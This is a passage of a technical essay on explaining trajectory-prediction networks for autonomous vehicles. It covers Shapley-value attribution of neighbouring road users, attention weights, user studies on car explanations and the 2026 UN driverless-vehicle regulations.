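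Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet by her account three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest equally well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results improved performance much more, because it helped the team find errors in the data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a reason to expect that readable models can be accurate, since a dataset often allows many models that are about equally good, and some of them may be readable. A low ADE is therefore poor evidence that a model predicts for good reasons, but researchers may be able to choose an equally accurate model that they can understand.

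It is less clear how far this applies to trajectories. Rudin makes her strongest claim for data with meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. Speed and distance are features of this kind, but the data has no column for whether a driver is about to give way. The older pedestrian results are mixed. The constant velocity model, which is very easy to understand, had a lower average error than several neural networks, but Social LSTM had a clearly lower ADE than the social force model, which is also easy to understand.

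Jacovi and Goldberg warn those who side with Rudin that a designer's claim that a model is inherently interpretable needs the same tests as any other explanation. Their example is attention, a mechanism by which a network weights its inputs. Researchers read these weights as explanations until later experiments cast doubt on that reading.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) responds to critics of post-hoc explanations, which are computed for a finished model. It grants that these explanations only approximate the model's reasoning, but argues that they can still be useful, as idealised models are in science. It cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists working with AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the AI. In another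 experiment it cites, by Wang and Yin, explanations improved people's ability to predict how a model's output would change with its input.

They also list studies with bad results. In one, people reported about as much trust after empty explanations as after real ones, and in another, teams of people and AI did worse with explanations than without.

I think the X-ray result answers Rudin less well than it seems to, because the punctuation example shows that users can benefit from false explanations. A radiologist can perhaps tolerate this, because she can check the marked spot on the X-ray.

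A developer looking for a fault in a network has nothing comparable to check an explanation against, and a false one would send her to the wrong part of the model.

### One forecast, four recipients

*Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?* (Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues) reports that developers currently deal with a predictor's failures by retraining it on new data, because they can't find the root cause. At the junction, the developer wants to know whether the network overestimates the chance of a turn for every car that rolls at 5 m/s, or only for this one. To find out, she has to make the same edit in thousands of recorded scenes. She has days to do this and can work with raw numbers. A plausible-sounding explanation is no use to her for being plausible, and favoring one may do harm, since the real reason could look as absurd as the walking direction at Hotel.

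The planner is software, so it can't use a sentence about the oncoming driver unless something turns the sentence back into numbers. It can use a forecast for each of its own options. Suppose the probability that the oncoming driver turns is 0.4 if the self-driving car keeps its speed and 0.7 if it brakes, because braking opens a gap. Braking then makes the turn it was meant to guard against more likely, which a single figure of 0.7 doesn't show.

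The Waymo and Argoverse recordings have ten steps per second. A predictor that updates its forecast at that rate also has only 100 milliseconds to produce both the forecast and its explanation. Deleting each of 20 neighbours in turn to see which one matters would require 20 extra runs of the network in that time.

The passenger asks why the car braked instead of driving on. "An oncoming car looked about to turn in front of us" is a good answer, and it is faithful if the forecast of a turn made the planner brake. Giving this answer doesn't require knowing why the network forecast the turn, so the passenger's explanation is much easier to provide than the developer's. For the same reason, an explanation that works for passengers is no evidence that anyone understands the predictor.

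An investigator has to find out what the network reacted to (the cause) and whether a careful driver would have reacted the same way (the justification). Months later, she can only do this by running the same version of the network on the same inputs, then on edited ones. If the car produced a written reason at the time, she should check it as she would a driver's statement.

### How people respond to explanations

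Most user studies on driving concern the car's own decisions, so they are evidence about planning. The most informative one on wrong explanations, *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024), showed 232 people simulated videos of a self-driving car, each 10 to 30 seconds long. Every participant saw nine scenarios three times, in random order. The car drove identically and lawfully each time, but the explanation, shown on the dashboard and spoken aloud, had three versions. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the accurate version named the pedestrian, another gave a cyclist as the reason, and the worst said the car was merging right because of a cyclist.

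Participants rated each video from 0 to 10 and chose between relying on the car and taking control:

| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

When only the car's stated reason was wrong, ratings of confidence in its driving fell by about a point and a half, although it drove just as well. When the car announced the wrong action, ratings fell further if that action would have caused an accident.

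The participants could see the pedestrian, however, so the study measures how people react to reasons that are visibly wrong. Repeating each scene probably made the errors easier to notice. A reason can also fit the scene but be false about the model. Suppose the network at the junction had not used the oncoming car's speed and had forecast a turn because most cars in that lane turn. A passenger who heard "it was still rolling" would have had no way to find out. Kaufman and colleagues also mention earlier work by Cabitza and colleagues, in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway.

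People don't always prefer the explanations that help them most. In a driving experiment by Koo and colleagues, which Kaufman and colleagues summarise, people drove most safely when the car told them both what it was doing and why, but they preferred to hear only why.

Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to produce explanations that are both faithful and pleasant to read. Their method, CEMA, explains the decisions of a planner called IGP2. To explain a lane change, it goes back to a moment before the change and simulates 100 ways in which the scene could have continued. In some the car changes lanes and in others it doesn't. CEMA then compares the two groups. For the car's purposes, it computes

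$$w = \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{lane change}] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{no lane change}]$$

where *r* is one of the quantities the planner cares about, such as the time to its destination. The purpose with the largest difference comes first. For causes outside the car, CEMA fits a simple classifier that predicts the lane change from what the other vehicles did, and ranks their actions by weight. The result is a short dialogue: the car changed lanes to arrive sooner, and staying would have been slower because the vehicle ahead was slowing down to turn.

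In the human evaluation of CEMA, 54 people watched animations of four scenarios and explained the car's behaviour in their own words. Another 200 people then rated explanations on a five-point scale. The explanations for each scenario were drawn from five by CEMA and the 25 best human ones. The average rating was about 3.3. Human explanations scored 0.16 lower than CEMA's, which was not a significant difference. When CEMA's explanations weren't highlighted, the difference grew to 0.22 and became significant.

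Half of the raters answered questions about trust before reading any explanations and half afterwards, and trust was slightly but significantly higher in the second group. Each rater saw ten explanations per scenario, of which fewer than two on average came from CEMA, so this comparison can't show that CEMA's explanations caused the difference. Raters who scored CEMA's explanations more highly also trusted the car more, but this may be because people who already trusted the car gave higher scores.

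The ratings measure plausibility, because the raters didn't know why the planner had changed lanes. The better evidence that CEMA's explanations are faithful is that it finds causes by simulating the planner. Gyevnar and colleagues checked these causes against explanations by the planner's designers. The causes also stayed much the same with fewer simulations or less accurate predictions of the other vehicles. CEMA needs a system it can run forward many times and features with a plain meaning. IGP2 meets both requirements, but a typical neural predictor only partly meets them.

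People also prefer explanations that mention a purpose. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), whether an explanation seemed to mention a purpose was the best predictor of how satisfying people found it, regardless of whether a human or a computer was driving. This preference suits IGP2, which does pursue a destination, but it can lead people to accept false explanations of forecasts. "She wants to get around the van" will satisfy most readers, even if the network has only extended a drift in the cyclist's track.

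The newer studies have the same gap. Twenty-five drivers aged 20 to 32 compared explanations from *UniDrive* (2026), a system that describes risks on the road, with those from other models. They preferred UniDrive's explanations more than 74% of the time on every criterion, and 82% of the time for trustworthiness. The drivers judged how trustworthy the explanations seemed, but nobody asked them to predict what the system would do next.

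Two studies outside driving checked whether people's trust was deserved. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw the AI's advice and could then switch. Those with experience of AI who read text explanations switched in 51.1% of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, but also in 36.9% of the cases where the AI was wrong and they were right. That was the best result of any explanation type for this group. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured false trust, the share of the answers people accepted that were wrong, with 25 people per condition. It was very high when a language model gave only arguments for its answer, and lowest when people saw the case for and against it. A car that gives only the reasons for its forecast likewise presents one side. At the junction, the case against would have included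 the 30% chance that the other driver would wait.

### What the law asks for

On 24 June 2026, the vehicle forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries may write into their own law. The other, UN Regulation 185, covers the approval of vehicles before sale. The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), so as of December 2026 they don't yet bind manufacturers.

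Manufacturers will have to run an audited safety management system, test their vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitor and report on them after sale, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) and Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). They will also have to present a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, describes this as a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market, rather than a single performance figure.

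None of these summaries mentions a duty to explain an individual forecast or manoeuvre. A manufacturer could include evidence about a predictor's reasons in its safety case, and an assessor could ask for it, but the safety case might also rest on test results alone. Much may depend on a guidance document about the evidence authorities should expect, which the UN working party scheduled for discussion in September 2026.

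The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring explanations, but the version adopted in 2024 hardly applies to vehicles directly. It obliges providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and Carrasco Limeros and colleagues cited a similar passage in the 2021 proposal as a motive for more readable predictors. However, Article 2(2) leaves vehicles to the EU's vehicle-approval law, Regulation 2018/858, and the European Commission only has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes further technical rules under that law. The Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions, in Article 86, covers listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so a passenger couldn't invoke it to find out why the car braked. UN regulations, by contrast, are part of the vehicle-approval system, either as requirements or as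 alternatives to EU rules (European Commission, 2025).

The legal duty to keep records would help the investigator most. IGARR's *United Nations new regulation for emergency lane keeping system* (2025) reports that the UN rules require a data storage system for automated driving, and that guidance from 2025 recommends giving authorised bodies the stored data promptly and in machine-readable form. Suppliers want to limit how much the system has to store. Their association, CLEPA, argues in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that excessive requirements would raise storage costs and complicate vehicle designs. For the crash at the junction, a record of speed and braking would be enough to establish that the car braked and when. To find out why the predictor gave the turn a probability of 0.7, the investigator would also need the tracks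 and map it received and a copy of the network as it was that day.

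## Can we find out which neighbours a trained predictor relied on?

The simplest test is to delete one neighbour at a time and rerun the forecast. Like other erasure tests, this fails when one input can have the same effect as another. In an example by Roelofs and colleagues, two pedestrians both block a car's path, so deleting either one leaves the forecast unchanged. Shapley values, which come from game theory, address this by testing each neighbour with every possible combination of the others.

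### Sharing out the error

Suppose a predictor's error for some target is 1.0 m with no neighbours, 0.6 m with only neighbour A, 1.1 m with only neighbour B, and 0.8 m with both. Adding A lowers the error by 0.4 m when there are no other neighbours and by 0.3 m when B is already there. A's Shapley value is the average of these two changes, −0.35 m. Adding B raises the error by 0.1 m on its own and by 0.2 m when A is already there, so B's Shapley value is +0.15 m.

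The two values add up to −0.2, the change from 1.0 m with no neighbours to 0.8 m with both. Deleting each neighbour separately from the full scene would have given −0.3 for A and +0.2 for B, which add up to −0.1, only half of the total change.

For any number of neighbours the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

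where *N* is the set of all neighbours, *S* is any group of them without *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the error when the network receives only that group. If the neighbours entered the scene one by one in random order, the fraction would be the probability that exactly the members of *S* came in before *i*. With two neighbours it is always one half.

Suppose the error is 1.0 m with neither of the two pedestrians in the scene and 0.4 m with one or both. Each pedestrian then gets −0.3, although removing either one from the full scene does not change the error.

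This takes a lot of computation. A scene with 24 neighbours has almost 17 million possible groups, so researchers usually draw random orderings of the neighbours, add them one at a time in each order, and average the changes.

The two main studies of trajectory predictors use opposite sign conventions. Jost and colleagues use the one in the example above, so a negative value means that a neighbour lowered the error. Makansi and colleagues give such neighbours positive values.

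### Pedestrians, cars and basketball players

To compute *v*(*S*), somebody has to decide what it means for a network not to receive a neighbour. Explanation methods for images often replace the missing part with zeros or an average, but a pedestrian with average coordinates is still a pedestrian. Makansi and colleagues cut the connection instead. In many predictors the merged vector for target *i* is an average over its neighbours,

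$$m_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j} a_{ij}\,e_{ij}$$

where $e_{ij}$ is the vector for the pair, $a_{ij}$ is 1 if the network treats *j* as a neighbour and 0 if not, and $n_i$ is the number of agents for which it is 1. Setting $a_{ij}$ to 0 takes *j* out of the calculation without any retraining. It also gives the others more weight. With four neighbours each counts for a quarter, and after one cut each of the rest counts for a third, so a neighbour's score partly reflects how much it had been diluting the others.

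The target's own past takes part in the sharing too, and "removing" it means replacing the track with that of someone standing still.

Scenes have different neighbours, so averaging the score of "neighbour 3" over a whole dataset would be meaningless. Makansi and colleagues instead average the score of the most helpful neighbour in each scene, and call the result the social interaction score. Under their sign convention, the invented scene above would contribute +0.35. Neighbour B would not count, because the score includes only the most helpful neighbour and cannot show that a neighbour harmed the prediction.

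On ETH-UCY, the Stanford Drone Dataset and nuScenes, the score was close to zero for the tested models, whose predictions depended almost entirely on the target's own past. A random agent, copied from another moment or scene and inserted as a neighbour, contributed almost the same amount as the real neighbours. In basketball, however, the other players contributed clearly, and much more than a random player did.

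Deleting all the neighbours at once gives the same picture. These are minADE figures for Trajectron++, a widely used predictor, and for Trajectron++Edge, a version by Makansi and colleagues with a separate connection for each neighbour:

| Dataset | Trajectron++, with neighbours | without | Trajectron++Edge, with neighbours | without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH-UCY | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
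| Stanford Drone | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| nuScenes | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| SportVU (basketball) | 4.86 | 6.62 | 4.78 | 7.49 |

The last row shows that the test does not always return zero, which would make it worthless. The basketball test set had only 100 scenes, but the effect is large. The two versions are almost equally accurate with all players present. Without the other players, one loses 1.76 and the other 2.71, so the second depended on those players considerably more.

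A score near zero could mean that the neighbours hardly influence people in these recordings, or that they do but the network has failed to learn it. Makansi and colleagues say that the score does not show which explanation is right, although their headline conclusion, that the models are unable to reason about interactions on these datasets, is closer to the second.

For ETH-UCY, I think the first is more likely than their wording suggests, because Schöller and colleagues could not lower a network's error even by giving it the neighbours' true future positions. When they supplied the neighbours' *past* positions, which are what an ordinary predictor receives, the error of their feed-forward network rose from 0.42 to 0.47 m. Similarly, in *GRIP++* (2019), including surrounding vehicles lowered the error, but widening the radius from 25 to 50 feet raised it again. Extra neighbours can apparently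 make predictions worse, and a score that keeps only the most helpful neighbour would not reveal this.

### Neighbours that make the forecast worse

Jost and colleagues looked for the damage. They scored every neighbour by its effect on NLL and divided the neighbours into those that lowered it, which they call Super Agents, and the rest, which they call Confounding Agents. Then they ran each model with all neighbours, with only the helpful ones, and with none. They tested five models: QEANet and LAformer on nuScenes, MTR and EDA on Waymo data, and BeTop, which forecasts two Waymo road users jointly. The minADE figures, in metres, are averages over several trained copies of each model:

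| Model | Data | All neighbours | Helpful only | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.053 | 0.961 | 1.116 |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 0.948 | 0.882 | 1.024 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |
| BeTop | Waymo, joint | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |

When neighbours are added to an empty scene one at a time, the most helpful first, QEANet's error falls by 15.5 cm and then rises by 9.2 cm as the unhelpful ones are added. All the neighbours together therefore lower the error by only 6.3 cm. The rise is much smaller on the scenes QEANet was trained on than on new ones. Jost and colleagues take this as a hint of overfitting, meaning that the network had learned to use neighbours that happened to go with the right answer in training.

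The paper's figures do not show that the near-cancellation is a flaw in every model, although the paper presents it as a general one. MTR and EDA improve by less than 1% when they receive only the helpful neighbours, and MTR's 5 mm improvement is far smaller than the variation between trained copies of the model. Both models become much less accurate, however, when they receive no neighbours.

### Why the studies disagree about neighbours

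Having neighbours at all lowers the error by about 6% for QEANet, 7% for LAformer, and 19 to 22% for the three Waymo-trained models. It makes no difference for Trajectron++ on nuScenes.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. Makansi and colleagues averaged over different kinds of road user, and their score ignores neighbours that make predictions worse. Jost and colleagues tested newer designs on vehicles. Both studies used nuScenes, so the recordings alone cannot explain the gap between no effect and 6%.

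The data probably explain more of the difference between nuScenes and Waymo. A Waymo model predicts eight seconds ahead from only one second of the target's own movement, so the car in front is more useful as an input. This is only a guess, because neither study trained the same model on both datasets with the same history length and prediction horizon.

All of these figures also come from networks that were trained with neighbours and then tested without them. A network trained without neighbours might have a lower error in an empty scene than MTR's 0.893 m, in which case the neighbours would carry less information than the 22% suggests. The 22% measures how much this trained network depends on neighbours, so it can help explain the network but not traffic itself.

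### Retrained copies disagree

If QEANet had found out which cars influence a driver, then another QEANet trained on the same recordings should have found the same ones. Jost and colleagues trained five copies that differed only in the random seed. For each neighbour they computed the share of copies in which it helped:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \mathbb{1}\left(\phi_{i,j} < 0\right)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so $r_i$ is 1 if the neighbour helped every copy and 0 if it helped none. If fair coin tosses had decided whether each neighbour helped each copy, all five copies would have agreed on about one neighbour in sixteen. The actual copies agreed about that often.

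Noise in a single network does not explain why the copies differ in how they use neighbours. Running one copy five times with different random numbers at prediction time left nearly every neighbour on the same side.

Jost and colleagues conclude that the decision-making depends unpredictably on the training run, but the measure exaggerates the problem in two ways.

The disagreement measure counts only whether each neighbour raises or lowers the error, not by how much. A parked car that lowers the error by a millimetre in one copy of the predictor and raises it by a millimetre in another counts as a full disagreement, the same as a cyclist whose effect swings by two metres. If most neighbours hardly affect the error, most of the signs are close to arbitrary.

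The other problem is that a neighbour's effect on the *error* depends on what the forecast would have been without it. Suppose a driver travels 20.0 metres. One copy forecasts 21.0 metres without the car in front and 20.5 with it, so its error falls from 1.0 to 0.5 and the car counts as helpful. Another copy forecasts 19.8 without the car and 19.3 with it, so its error rises from 0.2 to 0.7 and the car counts as harmful. The two copies give opposite results for the car, even though it shortened both forecasts by half a metre.

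The same difficulty affects the comparison with human judgement. Using the CausalAgents labels of who influenced the driver, Jost and colleagues found that the labelled agents helped MTR only slightly more often than chance, and that many of them made its forecasts worse. They took this as a sign of unfaithful decisions. But a network can respond to the right cyclist and still predict too much braking, which gives the cyclist a harmful score. Unlabelled agents helped about as often as chance, and the researchers inferred from this that the model does not prioritise the relevant agents. Their own deletion test contradicts this, because removing the labelled agents changed MTR's error almost five times as much as removing the others.

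Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, object that the labels leave out indirect influence. For example, an old man can slow the target down without coming near, by making a second pedestrian step aside into the target's way. Scoring a model against the labels would count it as wrong for using the old man, even though he did affect the target.

### A filter for the neighbours

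Jost and colleagues tried to repair the models with a conditional information bottleneck, a module that restricts how much information about the neighbours reaches the rest of the network. It sits just after the step that encodes the neighbours and needs no labels. Training adds a term to be made as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = -I(Y;T \mid X_2) + \beta\, I(X_1;T \mid X_2)$$

Here $X_1$ is the information about the neighbours, $X_2$ is the target's own track, *Y* is its future, and *T* is the compressed version of $X_1$ that the network keeps. The expression $I(Y;T \mid X_2)$ measures how much information *T* gives about the future beyond what the target's track already gives. The first term therefore rewards *T* for being useful, and the second penalises all the information it keeps about the neighbours, with weight β. Keeping information about a parked van that doesn't improve the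 forecast adds to the penalty without adding to the reward, so the network should learn to drop it.

It helped some models. MTR's minADE on the ordinary benchmark fell from 0.673 to 0.664 m and EDA's from 0.654 to 0.640 m. QEANet's fell from 1.053 to 1.042 m, but it improved by nearly as much with no neighbours, so better use of neighbours can't have been the main reason. LAformer and BeTop got worse. LAformer's minADE rose from 0.948 to 0.985 m, though the model became about three times less sensitive to noise in the input tracks.

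The results are mixed on the reasons behind the forecasts. The gap between using all neighbours and using only the helpful ones shrank for QEANet and nearly vanished for MTR and EDA, where it was already tiny. The average benefit from labelled agents that helped all five copies of MTR grew from about 0.5 to about 3 in NLL. But the number of such agents did not increase, and the copies still disagreed.

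The filter also reduced the response to the *relevant* agents. With it, removing the agents labelled relevant changed MTR's error by 58.1%, down from 61.7%, and removing the others changed it by 11.6%, down from 12.7%. EDA shows the same pattern. The influence of irrelevant agents fell slightly more in relative terms, as it should, but the filter seems mostly to have reduced the influence of all neighbours together. In Jost and colleagues' figures, the gain from having neighbours hardly changed for EDA (from 16.8 to 17.1 cm) and shrank for MTR (from 19.3 to 17.2 cm), although they write that it grew for both Waymo models.

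They acknowledge that the bottleneck leaves the core problem unsolved, because it cannot distinguish a cause from a coincidence. If a neighbour predicts the future only by accident in the training data, including it still improves the predictions enough to outweigh the bottleneck's penalty for using it.

### Choosing the helpful neighbours in hindsight

Jost and colleagues chose the helpful neighbours after comparing the forecasts with what happened, so the figure of 0.961 m for QEANet is not an accuracy that a better network would reach.

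Suppose a scene has ten neighbours with no real bearing on the target, and each shifts the error by 2 cm, up or down at random. On average, their combined effect is zero. But about five of them will lower the error, and keeping only those five reduces it by about 10 cm. Adding the other five raises it by about 10 cm again. Random noise therefore produces the same fall and rise in error that Jost and colleagues found.

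Deleting agents from a scene changes a real predictor's error noisily, so a search for deletions that lower the error would find many by chance. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted a few irrelevant agents at random, the error fell in 49.6% of scenes, and when they deleted every stationary agent, it fell in 51.0%.

Selection probably doesn't fully explain QEANet's results, because the harm was much weaker on its training scenes, which suggests that the network had also learned accidental patterns. One could easily separate the two effects by choosing the helpful neighbours with one trained copy and measuring the error with another, but Jost and colleagues don't report this test. Most of the 9 cm would probably disappear, since their copies agree on the helpful neighbours about as often as expected by chance.

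### Scenes the network has never met

Every Shapley value also depends on forecasts for scenes with most of the traffic missing. The method of Makansi and colleagues removes the target's own past as well. In half of all orderings, a neighbour is added before that past, so half of the neighbour's score comes from scenes in which the target is standing still.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) uses text classifiers to explain why this is a problem. If a network has learned to rate single words as positive or negative, a researcher can measure how much a word mattered by replacing it with a blank symbol and comparing the ratings. But the blank never appeared in training, so its rating is an arbitrary number left over from the network's random starting weights, and every importance score is a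 comparison with that number.

Jost and colleagues' results suggest that the Waymo models have this problem. The minADE of EDA's five copies has a standard deviation of 0.003 m with all neighbours present and 0.050 m with none, about seventeen times as large. For MTR it rises from 0.026 to 0.085 m. The copies perform almost identically in ordinary traffic but differ more on empty roads, as one would expect if the random seed determined behaviour that training had not. For QEANet, the standard deviation rises only from 0.010 to 0.014 m, so the explanation fits less well for the model whose copies disagreed about their neighbours.

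One way to check or reduce the effect is to replace a neighbour with a random one instead of leaving a gap. Makansi and colleagues did this with players from other games and reached the same conclusions about basketball.

The other is to train the model on incomplete inputs. Hase and colleagues trained their classifiers on texts with random words removed, which lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average and raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points. Roelofs and colleagues did something similar with the version of MultiPath++ trained on all agents, randomly dropping other road users with a probability of 10% during training. The model's sensitivity to the removal of irrelevant agents fell from 0.226 to 0.209 m per scene, but its ordinary error rose from 0.900 to 0.948 m. Dropping only stationary agents reduced the sensitivity to 0.183 m and the error to 0.819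 m. However, an investigator has to explain the network that was in the car, and this training produces a different one, even if it may be easier to explain.

Unfamiliar inputs also make it possible to hide what a model relies on. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes models that researchers built to discriminate illegally on ordinary inputs. The researchers made the models behave differently on the artificial inputs that a popular Shapley method uses, so the resulting explanations looked fair.

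### Explaining a forecast before the future is known

Neither study's scores can explain a live forecast to the planner or the passenger, because the scores depend on the forecast's error, which can't be measured until the target has moved. A developer working on recordings or an investigator can use them, because both already know what the target did, for example that the oncoming car at the junction waited after all.

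The remedy is to divide up the forecast itself, so that *v*(*S*) becomes, for example, the predicted speed or the probability that the oncoming car will turn. This also shows more directly what the predictor relied on. In the example of the two copies that each took off half a metre, the car in front would score −0.5 m in both.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Prediction of Longitudinal Trajectory Considering Driving Heterogeneity with Interpretability*, applied SHAP, a standard set of tools for estimating Shapley values, to a network that predicts the speed of cars on a motorway in Hangzhou. The target car's own past speed and acceleration had the largest Shapley values, and the speed and acceleration of the car ahead in the same lane also mattered. Wang and colleagues point out that this agrees with the classic theory of how drivers follow one another. The agreement makes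 the explanation plausible but doesn't test whether the explanation is faithful.

*Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* (2020) uses a different technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network from the forecast. At each layer, it divides each neuron's share of the result among the neurons that fed into it, keeping the total the same, until it reaches the neighbours and the target's past speeds. The technique doesn't require the true future or emptied scenes, but researchers must use their judgement to choose the rules for dividing the shares.

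Scoring a neighbour's effect on a forecast shows how strongly the network responded to that neighbour, but not whether that response was right. Checking this would require the same scene played twice, once with the neighbour and once without, which real traffic never provides. Rahimi and colleagues used simulated pedestrians instead. They removed one pedestrian, ran the simulation again and measured how far the target's path moved. Then they removed the same pedestrian from a predictor's input and measured how far its forecast moved. The difference between the two distances is the predictor's error about that neighbour.

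Across six predictors, this error averaged 0.02 to 0.05 for walkers who had no real influence and 0.33 to 0.72 for walkers who did. A closer look at one of the models, AutoBots, showed that its forecasts mostly changed too little, especially when the influence was indirect. In these simulations, the main fault was a weak response to the neighbours who mattered, and distraction by the others was minor. That is nearly the reverse of what Jost and colleagues emphasise, though simulated walkers, unlike real drivers, follow a few fixed rules.

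Rahimi and colleagues also found that removing several harmless walkers together often changed the target's path, typically when they removed more than two. The recorded path is then no longer correct for the scene without those walkers. This weakens the assumption behind the CausalAgents deletions and is another reason to be careful with scores that compare forecasts for nearly empty scenes with paths recorded in full ones.

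The most accurate of the six predictors, with an ADE of 0.237, was the worst at estimating the influence of neighbours. Its error was 0.72 for the neighbours who mattered. The predictor that estimated influence best had an ADE of 0.307.

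## Can attention weights, edited scenes or internal activations show why?

Many predictors compute an attention weight for each neighbour while making a forecast. Obtaining these weights takes much less computation than Shapley values, because a developer doesn't have to run the network again. The weights also don't depend on what the target does next, so a planner could have them before it needs to act. It is less clear whether they show what a forecast depends on.

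### What an attention weight measures

An attention layer merges the neighbours' vectors into one by taking a weighted average. For target *i*, it gives each neighbour *j* a score $s_{ij}$ computed from both agents' vectors, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and adds up the weighted vectors:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad m_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

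Here $v_j$ is a vector computed from neighbour *j*, and $m_i$ is the merged vector. The weights are all positive and add up to one. Suppose the target is the oncoming car at the junction, and the self-driving car has a weight of 0.7, a cyclist 0.2 and a parked van 0.1. These weights do not by themselves establish that the network forecast a turn mainly because of the self-driving car.

The weights alone do not show how much each agent influenced the prediction. If the self-driving car's vector has a length of 1 and the van's a length of 20, the car contributes a vector of length 0.7 to the sum and the van one of length 2. Earlier layers have usually mixed information between agents, so the van's vector may also describe the cyclist. The network also typically adds $m_i$ to the target's own vector. If $m_i$ is much shorter than that vector, no neighbour has much influence, even though the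 weights still add up to one.

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights explain the decisions of text classifiers. The weights often agreed only weakly with two other measures of a word's importance, one based on small changes to the input and one based on deleting words. Shuffling the weights among the words often hardly changed the output. For many texts, Jain and Wallace could also construct very different weights that gave nearly the same output, so the original weights were only one possible account of the decision.

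Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative attention weights separately for each text, and that no trained network had produced them. Training a whole network to give the same answers with different attention weights was harder, and the results varied by dataset. On some datasets, a network with equal, fixed attention weights did just as well as one that learned them, so there is little reason to expect attention to explain much there. They concluded that attention can provide *an* explanation without being the only one, and that researchers need to test it for each model and task.

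### Training attention to follow a rule

Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues (2025), in *TPK*, started from HPTR, a predictor whose attention looked wrong. HPTR is a transformer, a network built mostly from attention layers. In one Argoverse 2 scene, it gave very little weight to the car directly in front of the target and a lot to a car far behind. Baden's earlier thesis on the same model, *Prior Knowledge Integration for Feasible and Interpretable Trajectory Prediction* (2024), shows a scene in which 0.47 of the weight went to an invalid entry in the list of agents.

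Baden and colleagues therefore trained the attention to stay close to a hand-written rule, DG-SFM, which extends the social force model to mixed traffic. Each agent has an egg-shaped personal space that stretches in its direction of travel. A neighbour scores high if it is inside the target's space, or if the target is quickly moving deeper into the neighbour's space. So a car approaching fast from behind scores high, and a parked car that the target has already passed scores close to zero. A softmax makes these scores, β, add up to one.

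They tried two ways of combining the rule with the network's own weights α:

$$\frac{\alpha_{ij}\,\beta_{ij}}{\sum_k \alpha_{ik}\,\beta_{ik}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sigma_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij} + (1-\sigma_{ij})\,\beta_{ij}$$

The first multiplies the two and rescales the result. The second uses a gate σ, a number between 0 and 1 that the network learns for each neighbour. The gated version needs a training penalty for weights that depart from the rule, because otherwise the network could set every σ to 1 and the rule would have no effect. Baden and colleagues chose the gated version for their final model.

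Guiding the attention barely reduced accuracy. With six candidates, minADE was 0.82 m, the same as for an HPTR retrained without the rule. The final model, which also forces every forecast to be physically possible, has a minADE of 0.90 m. HPTR's developers released a version that reaches 0.69 m, but they trained it for 75 passes through the data instead of 30 and with a different objective.

Forecast error correlated weakly with how far attention departed from the rule. For each scene, the researchers averaged the absolute difference between α and β over the neighbours and correlated this average with minADE. The correlation was 0.13 in a network trained without the rule, 0.23 after guidance and 0.12 in the final model. With a cruder rule that scores neighbours only by distance, it was −0.13. Baden and colleagues suggest that a large departure from the rule could be used to alert a safety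 driver.

That would be a poor warning sign, because a correlation of 0.23 means that departures from the rule account for about 5% of the variation in error, and one of 0.12 for about 1.4%. Part of the correlation may reflect how many neighbours a scene has. Since α and β each add up to one, their average difference can reach 1 with two neighbours but only 0.05 with forty. According to the thesis, the 0.23 also refers to the network's weights before the gate mixed them with the rule, so it doesn't describe the weights used in the forecast.

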